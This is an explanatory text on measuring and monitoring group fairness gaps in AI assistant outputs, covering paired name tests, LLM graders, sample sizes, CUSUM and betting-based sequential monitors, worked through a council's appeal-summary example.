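The most direct method is to score a sample of real answers and compare the results by group. This captures everything that differs between groups in practice, including how people write and what they ask for. But it needs group labels, and it doesn't show why a gap exists.

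Suppose summaries omit the ground of appeal in 10% of disability appeals and 4% of housing appeals, whether or not the writer is using a second language. If disability accounts for 60% of appeals by second-language writers and 30% of appeals by other writers, the overall omission rates are 7.6% and 5.8%. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, although the two groups fare equally within each kind of appeal. The council should report both the overall gap and the comparison within each kind of appeal. The comparison helps it find the cause, but second-language writers still get worse summaries overall.

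A paired test sends the same request twice, changing only a group signal, such as a name. A consistent difference between the answers must therefore come from that signal. An organisation can run the test before anyone uses the system.

The weakness of changing only the name is that both copies have the same wording. A fluent letter with a foreign name still doesn't read as if a recent learner of the language wrote it. If the assistant overlooks grounds of appeal that come late in a letter, it will overlook them in both copies, and the test will find no gap. Rewriting the requests, as Zhou and colleagues did, can reproduce some of the differences in how groups word their requests, but neither method reproduces differences in what they ask about.

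User signals include corrections, complaints, thumbs-down ratings and requests to try again. They are easy to collect and can reveal kinds of error that nobody put on a checklist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a good way to use them. The company keeps conversations in which users flagged factual errors and tests new models on them, so each complaint can become a lasting test case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also counts how often the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged.

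As a measure of a gap between groups, user signals are much less reliable, because people differ in how often they notice and report errors:

reports per answer = error rate × chance that someone reports an error

A group with twice the error rate of another can appear to have half the rate if its members report a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 10% of the answers to group A are wrong and its members report 5% of those errors, while 5% of the answers to group B are wrong and its members report 20% of them. Group A then reports 0.5% of its answers and group B reports 1%. In the benefits office, residents never see the summaries, so only an officer who opens the original letter could report a bad one.

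The three sources would pick up different faults in the council's summaries:

| Fault | Scoring real summaries | Changing only the name | Officers' corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reacts to foreign names | Shows a gap but not its cause | Detects it | Unlikely to detect it |
| The assistant misses points that come late in a letter | Detects it | Misses it | Detect it only when an officer opens the letter |
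| The assistant invents a deadline | Detects it | Detects it only if it depends on the name | Often detect it |
| The assistant makes an error that is not on the checklist | Misses it | May detect it if someone compares the answers freely | Sometimes detect it |

For these appeals, scoring real summaries has to come first, because the council's main suspicion is about how people write. Paired tests are more useful when a system is given the user's name and the name should not affect the answer.

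### OpenAI's name test

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known paired test on real requests. They replayed messages from ChatGPT users as if the users had different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because its Memory feature had stored it.

The team used only the first message of each conversation. A user's second message responds to the first answer, so it may make no sense once that answer has changed. For each message, the team drew two names at random from each group and generated an answer for each name, which gave four comparisons between any two groups. The team used 30 names to compare women and men, and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. It made the racial comparisons within each gender, so it compared answers to Black women, for instance, with answers to White women.

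GPT-4o then graded the answers in three ways. It first scored each answer on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. For GPT-4o mini, the model the team studied most closely, no quality differed significantly by gender or race. This is reassuring about the effect of names, but it doesn't show that women and men got equally good answers in practice, because the test compared answers to identical messages.

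The second measure was meant to detect harmful stereotypes. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name. If a woman gets education projects and a man gets engineering projects, the difference may reflect a stereotype. But if the model picks between the two meanings at random with equal probability, this will happen in 25% of pairs of answers, and the reverse in another 25%.

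The team therefore subtracted one from the other:

net stereotype rate = share of forward pairs − share of reverse pairs

In a forward pair, each person gets the answer the stereotype would assign to them, and in a reverse pair, the answers are swapped. A model that ignores the name has an expected net rate of zero, however often it produces stereotyped pairs by accident. For GPT-4o mini, reverse pairs were about a tenth as common as forward ones, so most of what the grader flagged was not accidental.

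In the ECE example, the difference between the names disappeared when the team changed "5" to "some" in the request. One striking pair of answers is therefore not enough to support a conclusion, although such pairs are the results that tend to circulate in public.

When the team told the grader which answer had gone to which group, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same after they swapped the groups. The team solved this by hiding the groups and asking the grader whether a harmful stereotype would give the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, the other way round, or neither. The grader also judged each pair in both orders, because graders can favour whichever answer comes first.

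The net rate of gender stereotypes on random messages stayed below 0.1% for all six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were mostly lower than those for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

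On 19 tasks chosen because they had shown bias, four models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, than before it. This suggests that the test detects real differences between models, although the same grader scored both versions. Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, so testers should deliver the signal the same way the real product does.

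The third measure was a search for differences that nobody had specified, in four steps:

1. The grader reads seven requests at a time, each with an answer for either group, and suggests patterns in at most six words, such as "uses simpler language".
2. It merges patterns that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It checks every pair of answers for each remaining pattern.
4. The researchers keep the patterns that differ significantly between groups, with a stricter threshold the more patterns they test.

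For GPT-4o mini, the grader judged that the answer to the woman's name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it judged the answer to the woman's name more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of pairs. These differences are small, and human raters often disagreed with the grader about which text was simpler. The researchers call this part a proof of concept, but it is still a valuable addition to a monitoring programme because it can find differences that the writers of a checklist did not think of.

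### How far people agreed with the grader

Eloundou's team measured the correlation between GPT-4o's stereotype ratings and the average ratings of crowd workers recruited online, using about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
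| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are strong enough to rely on, but the Hispanic results are not, so a low measured rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users is weak evidence that such stereotypes are rare. The direction figures are less informative than the correlations because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where the sign means little.

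The researchers also tried graders from other companies and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for the Hispanic comparison the largest Llama model's correlation was 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. With so few pairs, this could be luck. Testing several graders for each group would still be worthwhile, since the best one for gender may not be the best for race.

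### When a net rate could be chance

Suppose a developer grades 1,000 pairs of answers and finds a forward stereotype in 31, a reverse one in 19 and neither in 950. The net rate is 3.1% − 1.9% = 1.2 percentage points. Reporting only the forward pairs would give 3.1%, most of which could be due to chance.

To see whether the remaining 1.2 points could be chance too, the developer can ignore the 950 pairs with no stereotype, because they contain no information about direction. If names made no difference, each of the other 50 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between forward and reverse counts would then have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. The test statistic is:

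z = (31 − 19) / √(31 + 19) = 12 / 7.07 ≈ 1.7

The usual threshold for significance is a z of 1.96. Even if the model ignored names, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten, so the developer can't rule out chance. The developer also hasn't shown that the model is fair, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.6 points, and a true rate of 2.6 points would be higher than the rate that made GPT-3.5 Turbo stand out. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, z would be 2.4, which is significant.

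This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. They would not be independent if they came from 250 requests with four comparisons each, because four pairs based on the same request, such as one for a bedtime story, tend to have similar results. The developer should then average the four results for each request and treat that average as one observation. The calculation also assumes a single test, so a monitor that repeats the test every month needs a stricter rule.

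A net rate near zero can hide biases that cancel out. If a model stereotypes women in career advice and does the reverse just as often in stories, the net rate is zero, but people asking about careers are still badly served. Eloundou and colleagues rarely saw such reversals. Computing the rate for each task is an easy way to check for them.

### The name test in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which describes the model's risks and test results, includes a later version of the test. In each test conversation, the user gives a first name, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still grades the responses. The card covers only names associated with men and women, and it plots the scores without discussing them.

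The test now uses just over 600 requests, all chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI describes them as about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, and divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. Hard requests are useful for comparing models because almost no pair would show bias on random messages.

Dividing by ten is more doubtful. The requests were hard for GPT-4o mini, and a newer model may have different weaknesses. If it handles fairy tales well but stereotypes people in requests that GPT-4o mini handled properly, the test will not include those requests and the estimate will be too low. The score is therefore better for checking whether an old problem has come back than for estimating how much bias users encounter.

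The 2026 scores are also not comparable with the 2024 rates, because the requests are different and the name now appears in the conversation itself instead of coming through Memory or a profile. In a section on disallowed content, OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare scores from different cards because graders, datasets and policies change over time, and the same caution applies to bias scores.

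Later cards give less to compare. In August, OpenAI gave free users a new default model for everyday chats, and its card for that update reports no bias test. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has no section on bias and does not list the 2024 study among its references. OpenAI may still run the test internally, as it said in 2024 that it would. But a deployer that wants to know how these models respond to names would have to run its own test.

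The name test could reach beyond the first message by using a technique from the July card. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 would break content rules, OpenAI had the new model rewrite only the last answer in stored conversations. The earlier answers in such a name test would be the ones the original user received, so it would still partly miss any bias that builds up over a long conversation.

### Political bias and low averages

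OpenAI has also measured whether ChatGPT treats people differently according to their politics. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers wrote roughly 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version on immigration was a complaint about "racist border militarization", and another described the country as being invaded.

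A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue
- refusing to answer without a good reason

This test lets the wording vary with the viewpoint instead of changing only a name, so it can detect unequal treatment that depends on how people ask. But because the questions are no longer equivalent, a difference between two answers may be reasonable.

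The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so small differences near the bottom of the scale probably mean little.

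When the researchers applied the same method to a sample of live traffic, they estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that this is partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions. The arithmetic is:

overall rate = share of relevant requests × rate among those requests

If one request in 1,000 were politically slanted, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 10% of the answers to those requests were biased. The published estimate is therefore good evidence that the average user rarely sees political bias, but much weaker evidence about what someone who often argues with ChatGPT about immigration sees. The evaluation also left out answers that use web search, a significant gap for questions about current politics.

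The council could make the same mistake. If the assistant ruined 20% of the summaries for second-language writers and none of the others, only 0.8% of all summaries would be ruined. Reporting only the overall rate would make the problem look minor. Each rate needs a stated denominator, and the most useful one is the set of requests in which the problem could have occurred.

Averages can also give a poor film recommendation the same weight as a refused medical claim. *HALF* (2025) addresses this by giving results for severe, moderate and mild harms weights of 3, 2 and 1. But it counts news summaries and general-purpose chatbots as mild, and an organisation that classified its own uses by type of task might count benefit appeals as mild too. The weight should depend on what happens to the person affected. Weights this small also make little difference to a rare use in live traffic, since one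 request in 1,000 with a weight of 3 still contributes only about 0.3% of the total. Reporting high-stakes uses separately is simpler.

A tester can also search for where a model does worst. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025), a program alters test questions that have produced biased answers and tries them in new subject areas. A grader gives high scores only to bias that the user did not request and that is irrelevant to the question. For gender, bias was more likely in questions about parental care. This method would be a good way to prepare for an untested use, but the resulting rates would be a poor estimate of bias in everyday use because the program keeps the questions on which the model fails.

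### Fresh test material

A fixed set of questions can lose its value over time. If developers train or tune a model on those questions, its score may improve only because of that exposure. To avoid this, *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses new BBC and Reuters stories in each round of testing.

For each story, the test sends the model a headline, a short description, a statement of who the user is, and a question. The user might be Muslim, a rural American or a student, and might ask how the story affects their community or how they should feel about it. With 42 identities and seven questions, one story produces 294 requests. The team ran the test 12 times on 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

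The main score compares answers to the same question across related identities, such as seven religious groups. Since a model's answers also vary when the same person asks twice, the method subtracts that ordinary variation when repeated answers are available:

framing score = average difference between identities − average difference between repeats for one identity

If the result is negative, the score is zero. Subtracting random variation serves the same purpose as subtracting reverse stereotypes in the name test.

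Answers differed most when users asked which actions or policies in the story would directly affect their lives. Differences in emotional tone varied less from question to question. Haque and colleagues treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers, not as proof that a model is biased or permanently worse than another.

That caution is necessary because the test's standing instructions tell the model that it is an expert on how news affects demographic groups and that it should avoid generic statements. A model that follows them will give different groups different answers. This is often appropriate, since a change in pensions, for example, affects a senior citizen more than a student.

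The other problem is that the test measures difference with TF-IDF, which compares the words in the answers and gives more weight to rare ones. It does not compare meaning, although the paper calls the score semantic. An answer for a Hindu reader and an answer for a Buddhist reader can differ simply because each mentions the reader's religion. Subtracting the variation between repeats does not remove this difference, since repeated answers for the same reader mention the same religion. Opposite statements such as "your payments will rise" and "your payments will fall" count as nearly identical.

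Fresh material is still worth using, with a better measure. The council could draw new letters each month and apply its checklist to the summaries. However, the gap may then grow because the new letters are harder and not because of the assistant, so it is best to run a fixed set as well. If the gap grows in both sets, the assistant has probably changed, but if it grows only in the fresh set, the letters are the more likely explanation.

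### When the grader creates the gap

A grader that makes more mistakes about one group's answers can produce a gap where none exists. Let q be the true share of good answers, f the share of good answers that the grader wrongly fails, and m the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. The pass rate that the monitor reports is:

measured pass rate = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × m

Suppose 90% of the answers are good for both groups and the grader catches every bad one. If it wrongly fails 2% of the good answers for one group and 6% for the other, the measured pass rates are 88.2% and 84.6%. The monitor then reports a gap of 3.6 points when the true gap is zero. Grading 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

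This could easily happen with the council's letters. A grader that misreads a letter by a second-language writer may mark a correct summary as containing something that isn't in the letter.

The grader can also hide a real gap, which is more worrying. Suppose summaries omit the ground of appeal for 10% of second-language writers and 5% of other residents. If the grader notices every omission for the other residents but only half of those for second-language writers, it reports 5% for both groups. This is plausible because the grader may miss a late or oddly worded point for the same reason the assistant did. A grader from a different company may reduce these shared errors, but checking whether it has requires a comparison with human readers.

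**Human samples by group.** People should grade a random sample from each group without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the sample should include answers that the grader passed. The council can then estimate f and m separately for each group and solve for the true share of good answers:

q = (measured pass rate − m) / (1 − f − m)

In the first example, this gives 0.882 / 0.98 and 0.846 / 0.94, both 90%. One agreement rate for the whole sample would not be enough. Second-language writers make up 4% of appeals, so a grader could be wrong about nearly all of their letters and still agree with people more than 95% of the time.

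The samples also need to be large enough. With 300 good summaries from each group, the difference between error rates of 2% and 6% has a margin of error of about 3 points, just small enough to distinguish the difference from zero. With 100 from each group, the margin is more than 5 points. The council gets only 200 appeals a week from second-language writers, so it would need about two weeks' worth. Human readers make mistakes too, so two people should read some of the same letters independently. Judgements about stereotypes also depend on who the readers are. Eloundou's team recruited equal numbers of men and women to rate gender stereotypes, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with both.

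If the grader and the assistant change in the same week, nobody can tell which one changed the measured gap. The council should therefore use a pinned version of the grader, which is a dated model name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model, and keep the grader's instructions unchanged. OpenAI has this advantage because it still uses GPT-4o for the name test. But the human ratings from 2024 concerned answers by older models, and GPT-4o may be less accurate on newer models' answers, so a fixed grader still needs occasional checks against human ratings.

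**Regrading old answers.** Providers eventually retire pinned versions, and the council will then have to change graders. Before it does, it should use the new grader to rescore answers that the old one scored. Suppose the baseline gap was 2 points under the old grader, and the latest answers show a gap of 3.5 points under the new one. If the baseline answers show a gap of 3.4 points under the new grader, almost all of the apparent increase comes from the change of grader.

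The council can regrade only if it has kept the letters, the summaries and the group labels. EU law may require it to delete sensitive labels after a fixed period, so it should also keep a permanent set of artificial letters, written in several styles, with summaries from each version of the assistant. The council can use this set to check whether a new grader is stricter with one style of letter than the old one was, but not to measure the size of the gap among real residents.

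## Telling a change from chance

Suppose 10% of the assistant's summaries for second-language writers are wrong. In a sample of 125, the council might find nine wrong summaries one week and 16 the next, even though the assistant has not changed. A monitor has to tell swings like this apart from real changes. Its false alarm rate is how often it signals a change when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. With a fixed number of cases, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay.

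### How many letters the council has to check

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For a share p measured on n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the council needs four times as many cases to halve it.

Suppose the assistant summarises 90% of other residents' appeals correctly and 85% of those by second-language writers. The council wants a test at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no gap, the test would report one only 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of finding a real 5-point gap. The number of second-language letters it has to check is:

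n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_s(1 − p_s) + p_o(1 − p_o)/r] / (p_s − p_o)²

p_s is the share of second-language writers' letters that were summarized correctly, p_o is the same share for other residents' letters, and r is the number of other residents' letters checked for each second-language letter. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If staff can check 250 randomly chosen letters a week, about ten will be by second-language writers, so r is 24 and n is about 412. Collecting 412 letters by second-language writers would take about 41 weeks. The model would be updated five times in that period, so the result would be an average across versions and might not describe any of them accurately.

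If staff instead check 125 letters from each group a week, r is 1 and n rises to 683, but the council reaches that number in under six weeks and checks fewer than 1,400 letters in total instead of about 10,300. The split doesn't have to be even. Checking 100 second-language letters and 150 others a week would also take about six weeks. However, the council has to know which letters come from second-language writers before it chooses which to check.

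Dividing the same effort among several uses quickly removes the advantage. If staff split the 250 checks equally among four uses, each use gets about 31 letters per group a week, and staff need about 22 weeks to get an answer.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the smallest gap that a test is likely to find. In the eight weeks between two updates, random checking would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more, while equal samples would detect gaps of about 4 points or more. An organisation should report the smallest detectable gap with every result. *KAISEN*, the paper on auditing clinical risk models, shows why. In its simulated data, error rates differed by 11 points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few positive cases that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or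 more. The non-significant result was therefore no evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

### Why weekly testing produces false alarms

The sample size formula assumes that the council tests once, at the end, but a monitor tests every week, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the council tests each week's new letters separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

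The council could instead test all the letters collected so far. This adds fewer false alarms, because most of the data in each test were also in the one before. Doctors running clinical trials have long faced this problem, since they want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. The right-hand column below comes from the 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, and the middle column follows from the formula above.

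| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm, new cases each time | Chance of a false alarm, all cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

With either method, the chance of a false positive keeps rising. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that someone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test is significant will, in most typical situations, eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect. In simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, even a stopping rule that also took statistical power into account led to more than twice the intended false positive rate by 10,000 observations.

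The council could use a much stricter threshold for each test, but it would then miss most moderate gaps. A method designed for repeated testing would work better.

### The cumulative sum monitor

A cumulative sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from week to week. A gap of 5 points may be too small to stand out in any single week, but it pushes the sum up week after week. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds the method in steps. The monitor first subtracts the baseline from each week's gap and divides by the standard error, which gives a standardised deviation z. It then updates the sum:

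C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long run of good weeks from hiding a later problem.

If each group has 125 letters a week and 90% of summaries are correct in both groups, the standard error of the weekly gap is 3.8 percentage points. The table shows six weeks of invented data, with a baseline of zero, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4.

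| Week | Measured gap | In standard errors (z) | Sum (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −4 points | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 points | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7 points | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 points | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 6 points | 1.6 | 4.3, alarm |

No single week would have been significant in an ordinary test, which requires 1.96 standard errors. The sum also gives a rough date for the change, which is the week after the sum was last at zero. Here that is week 3, which the council could compare with the supplier's release dates.

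Bourazas gives an approximation for the average time between false alarms:

average time ≈ [e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average time to a false alarm is 338 weeks, or about six and a half years. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables that give 335 for the same settings. If the 5-point gap opens, it will equal 1.3 standard errors of the weekly figure, and detecting it will take about six weeks on average. In that time, the office would process about 1,200 appeals from second-language writers.

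The monitor above detects only a gap that hurts second-language writers. Detecting changes in both directions requires two sums, which halves the time between false alarms to 168 weeks in SAS's tables. The best allowance is half the change the organisation most wants to detect, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a change of one standard error.

### Alarms that look at one window at a time

Commercial tools often judge each period separately. SageMaker Clarify, for instance, raises an alarm only if the whole confidence interval for one window of data lies outside the allowed range. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example with a two-day window and an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1.

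The interval prevents many false alarms, but it makes the tool very insensitive to small groups. Suppose the council used this rule with a limit of 10 points and checked 250 random letters a week. If the window contained ten second-language letters and 90% of the other summaries were correct, the alarm would go off only if at least six of those ten summaries were wrong. Because each new window discards the earlier results, five wrong summaries every week for a year would never trigger it.

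Larger samples help, but a single window still ignores evidence from earlier weeks. With 125 letters from each group, the council could set the limit for one week's gap at 10.4 points, which gives the same false alarm rate as the cumulative sum monitor, about one in 338 weeks. It would then take about ten weeks on average to detect the 5-point gap, compared with six for the cumulative sum monitor. A single window is better suited to sudden, large failures, and would usually catch a 15-point gap in the first week. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both kinds of monitor together, and the council could do so with little extra work because both use the same letters.

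### A measured trade-off

The figure of 338 weeks assumes that the council knows the baseline exactly and that weekly gaps vary in a regular way. The evidence is mixed on how well the method works when those assumptions are only roughly true. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a cumulative sum monitor tracking performance in patient subgroups had few false alarms and short detection delays.

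*KAISEN* is less encouraging. It simulated three randomly generated patient populations for each of 16 diseases, giving 48 runs. The monitor compared uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, with commercially insured patients. In each window of 1,200 patients, it measured the gaps in true and false positive rates and kept the larger one. Eight windows served as the baseline. From window 20 of 40, the simulation made the model miss more real cases among uninsured and Medicaid patients.

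The team tried three alarm limits, each a multiple of the standard deviation in the baseline windows.

| Limit | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 |

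Going from the lowest limit to the highest cut false alarms by more than four fifths, but the faulty model then scored an average of about 3,400 patients before the alarm, instead of 1,800. The true delay is longer, because the average leaves out changes that the monitor never detected.

These averages don't show how unevenly the errors were distributed, which is a more serious problem. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms occurred in populations generated from one of the three random seeds (the numbers that start the simulation), at a rate of about one every seven windows. Seven of the eight missed changes occurred in populations from another seed. The populations where the monitor missed changes had noisy baselines, which made changes harder to detect and also raised the limit, because it was set as a multiple of that noise.

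The study used only three seeds and simulated patients, so its exact numbers are of little use to a real hospital or council. But the finding is a good reason not to copy an alarm limit from another organisation or from a vendor's default settings. Each organisation should base its limit on its own data and on how many false alarms it decides its staff can investigate.

### Testing by betting

Unlike a cumulative sum monitor, the method in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) needs neither a baseline nor a standard error. An imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. If the system is fair, the bets make no money on average, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness.

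The council could play the game as follows:

1. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each round, the sceptic chooses a stake λ, based only on earlier rounds.
3. The council checks one summary for a second-language writer and one for another resident. It sets a = 1 if the summary for the second-language writer is wrong, b = 1 if the other one is wrong, and each to 0 otherwise.
4. The sceptic's wealth changes according to the result:

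W_t = W_{t−1} × [1 + λ_t × (a_t − b_t)]

5. If the wealth reaches 20, the council concludes that there is a gap.

The limit of 20 is 1/α, where α is the 5% false alarm rate that the council accepts. If there is no gap, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory about fair games. This bound holds however long monitoring lasts, so the council can check after every letter and stop whenever it likes, with a total chance of a false alarm of at most 5%.

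With a fixed stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth grows by 20% when only the second-language writer's summary is wrong and shrinks by 20% when only the other summary is wrong. It doesn't change when both are right or both are wrong. If 85% of summaries are correct for second-language writers and 90% for the others, a typical week of 125 pairs has about 17 gains and 11 losses. That multiplies the wealth by 1.2^17 × 0.8^11, or about 1.9. At that pace, starting from 1, it passes 20 in the fifth week.

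The council wouldn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that learns it from earlier results and can bet in either direction, with stakes between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the expected number of rounds needed to detect a gap Δ is, up to a constant factor, at most:

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

Halving the gap therefore takes a little more than four times as many letters. To allow for a tolerated gap ε, the sceptic plays one game in each direction, subtracting ε from the difference each time, and the council acts if the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, or 40. If the council tolerates 2 points, a true gap of 5 points exceeds the tolerance by only 3, and detecting it takes roughly three times as long as with no tolerance.

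The checked letters do not have to be a random sample either. For example, the council might check a larger share of planned refusals than of planned grants. It can still run the test if it knows how likely each letter was to be chosen and weights the results accordingly, but the test will take longer.

Chugg's team compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Uncorrected, the ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate at each new test mostly controlled the false alarms but made the tests slow. Betting kept to the intended false alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate. The paper gives the gap in the income data as about 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two proportions, so the speeds on that dataset are hard to interpret, but the results on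 the other two support the same conclusion.

### When the gap opens late

Betting is weaker as a long-term monitor because a fixed stake slowly loses money while the system is fair. At a stake of 0.2, one gain and one loss leave the sceptic with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the earlier wealth. If 10% of summaries are wrong in both groups, the wealth falls to about 0.01 after ten weeks. If a 5-point gap opened then, the sceptic would need about 12 weeks instead of five to reach 20. Learning the stake reduces this loss because the algorithm bets very little when it detects no gap.

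A more direct remedy is to start a new bet every week and add up the wealth of all the bets. A bet that starts when the gap opens has no earlier losses to make up. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) developed this idea into a general method for detecting changes. Suppose the council puts in 1 unit each week and sets the alarm to go off when the total reaches 338. While there is no gap, the bets are fair, so the total cannot on average exceed the amount put in. The average time to a false alarm must therefore be at least 338 weeks.

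At the pace of the earlier example, the total would pass 338 in the eighth week after the gap opened, about two weeks later than the cumulative sum monitor would detect it. But the betting method's guarantee holds without assuming that weekly gaps follow a particular distribution, which helps when the counts are small. The cumulative sum is probably good enough for the council's main use, with 125 letters from each group, and easier to explain to managers, but the betting method is safer for a use with ten letters a week.

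### Watching many gaps at once

An organisation that monitors four uses and makes five group comparisons in each has 20 streams of results. If each stream has a false alarm every 338 weeks on average and the streams are independent, the organisation will get a false alarm about every 17 weeks. Staff who investigate three false alarms a year may start to ignore real alarms.

Raising the limit on each stream from 4 to 7 brings the overall rate back to about one false alarm in 350 weeks. But it also raises the average time to detect a 5-point gap from six weeks to about nine, which is longer than the time between updates. These figures also assume that each stream gets 125 checks per group each week, or 5,000 in total, which the council could manage only with an automated grader.

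Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. If one alarm in ten is false, staff have still spent most of their time on real problems. According to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), controlling this rate over an indefinite period makes the alarm threshold rise with time, so a late change can go undetected for a very long time. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) avoids this by letting the permitted error grow with the time the monitor has been running. Its method runs a separate betting monitor for each stream and compares all their totals at each step.

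Most organisations will find it simpler to watch fewer things closely. The council could check appeal summaries and housing translations every month, and staff meeting minutes once a year.

### Deciding that a gap is small enough

The monitors described so far can raise an alarm, but they cannot establish that a system is acceptable. If there is no alarm, the gap may be small or there may be too little data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test that can either raise an alarm or establish that the system is acceptable. It is for outside auditors who can query a model but cannot look inside it.

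The auditor first sets a tolerated gap, which was 5 points in their experiments. After each query, the test compares how well two explanations fit the results:

Λ = log(best fit with a gap above 5 points / best fit with a gap of at most 5 points)

The auditor concludes that the gap is too large if Λ reaches 2.77, and accepts the model if Λ falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the result is inconclusive. The researchers borrowed these limits from a simpler test, so the limits do not guarantee a particular error rate, unlike the limit in the betting method.

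The team tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and ran each audit 20 times. In one model, the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners differed by 17 points. The auditor rejected this model in every run, after 191 queries on average. When the gap was 9 points, the auditor needed about 2,350 queries and reached no conclusion in a quarter of the runs. A third audit compared true positive rates, which differed by 7.5 points, and was inconclusive in 80% of runs. A gap just above the tolerance is very hard to distinguish from one just below it, so an organisation should decide in advance what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

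For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed test that used its full budget. It was right in every run for the 7.5-point gap, but it could not have been wrong there, because its budget covered every case they had used to calculate the true gap. The comparison therefore exaggerates the loss of accuracy from stopping early.

Seeing the model's internal scores, instead of only its yes/no predictions, sometimes helped the auditor a lot. With the scores, the 9-point gap took about 700 queries. For true positive rates, the scores gave no consistent advantage. The council cannot use this approach, because a written summary does not come with a score for whether it includes the ground of appeal.

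### Fairness as a formal property

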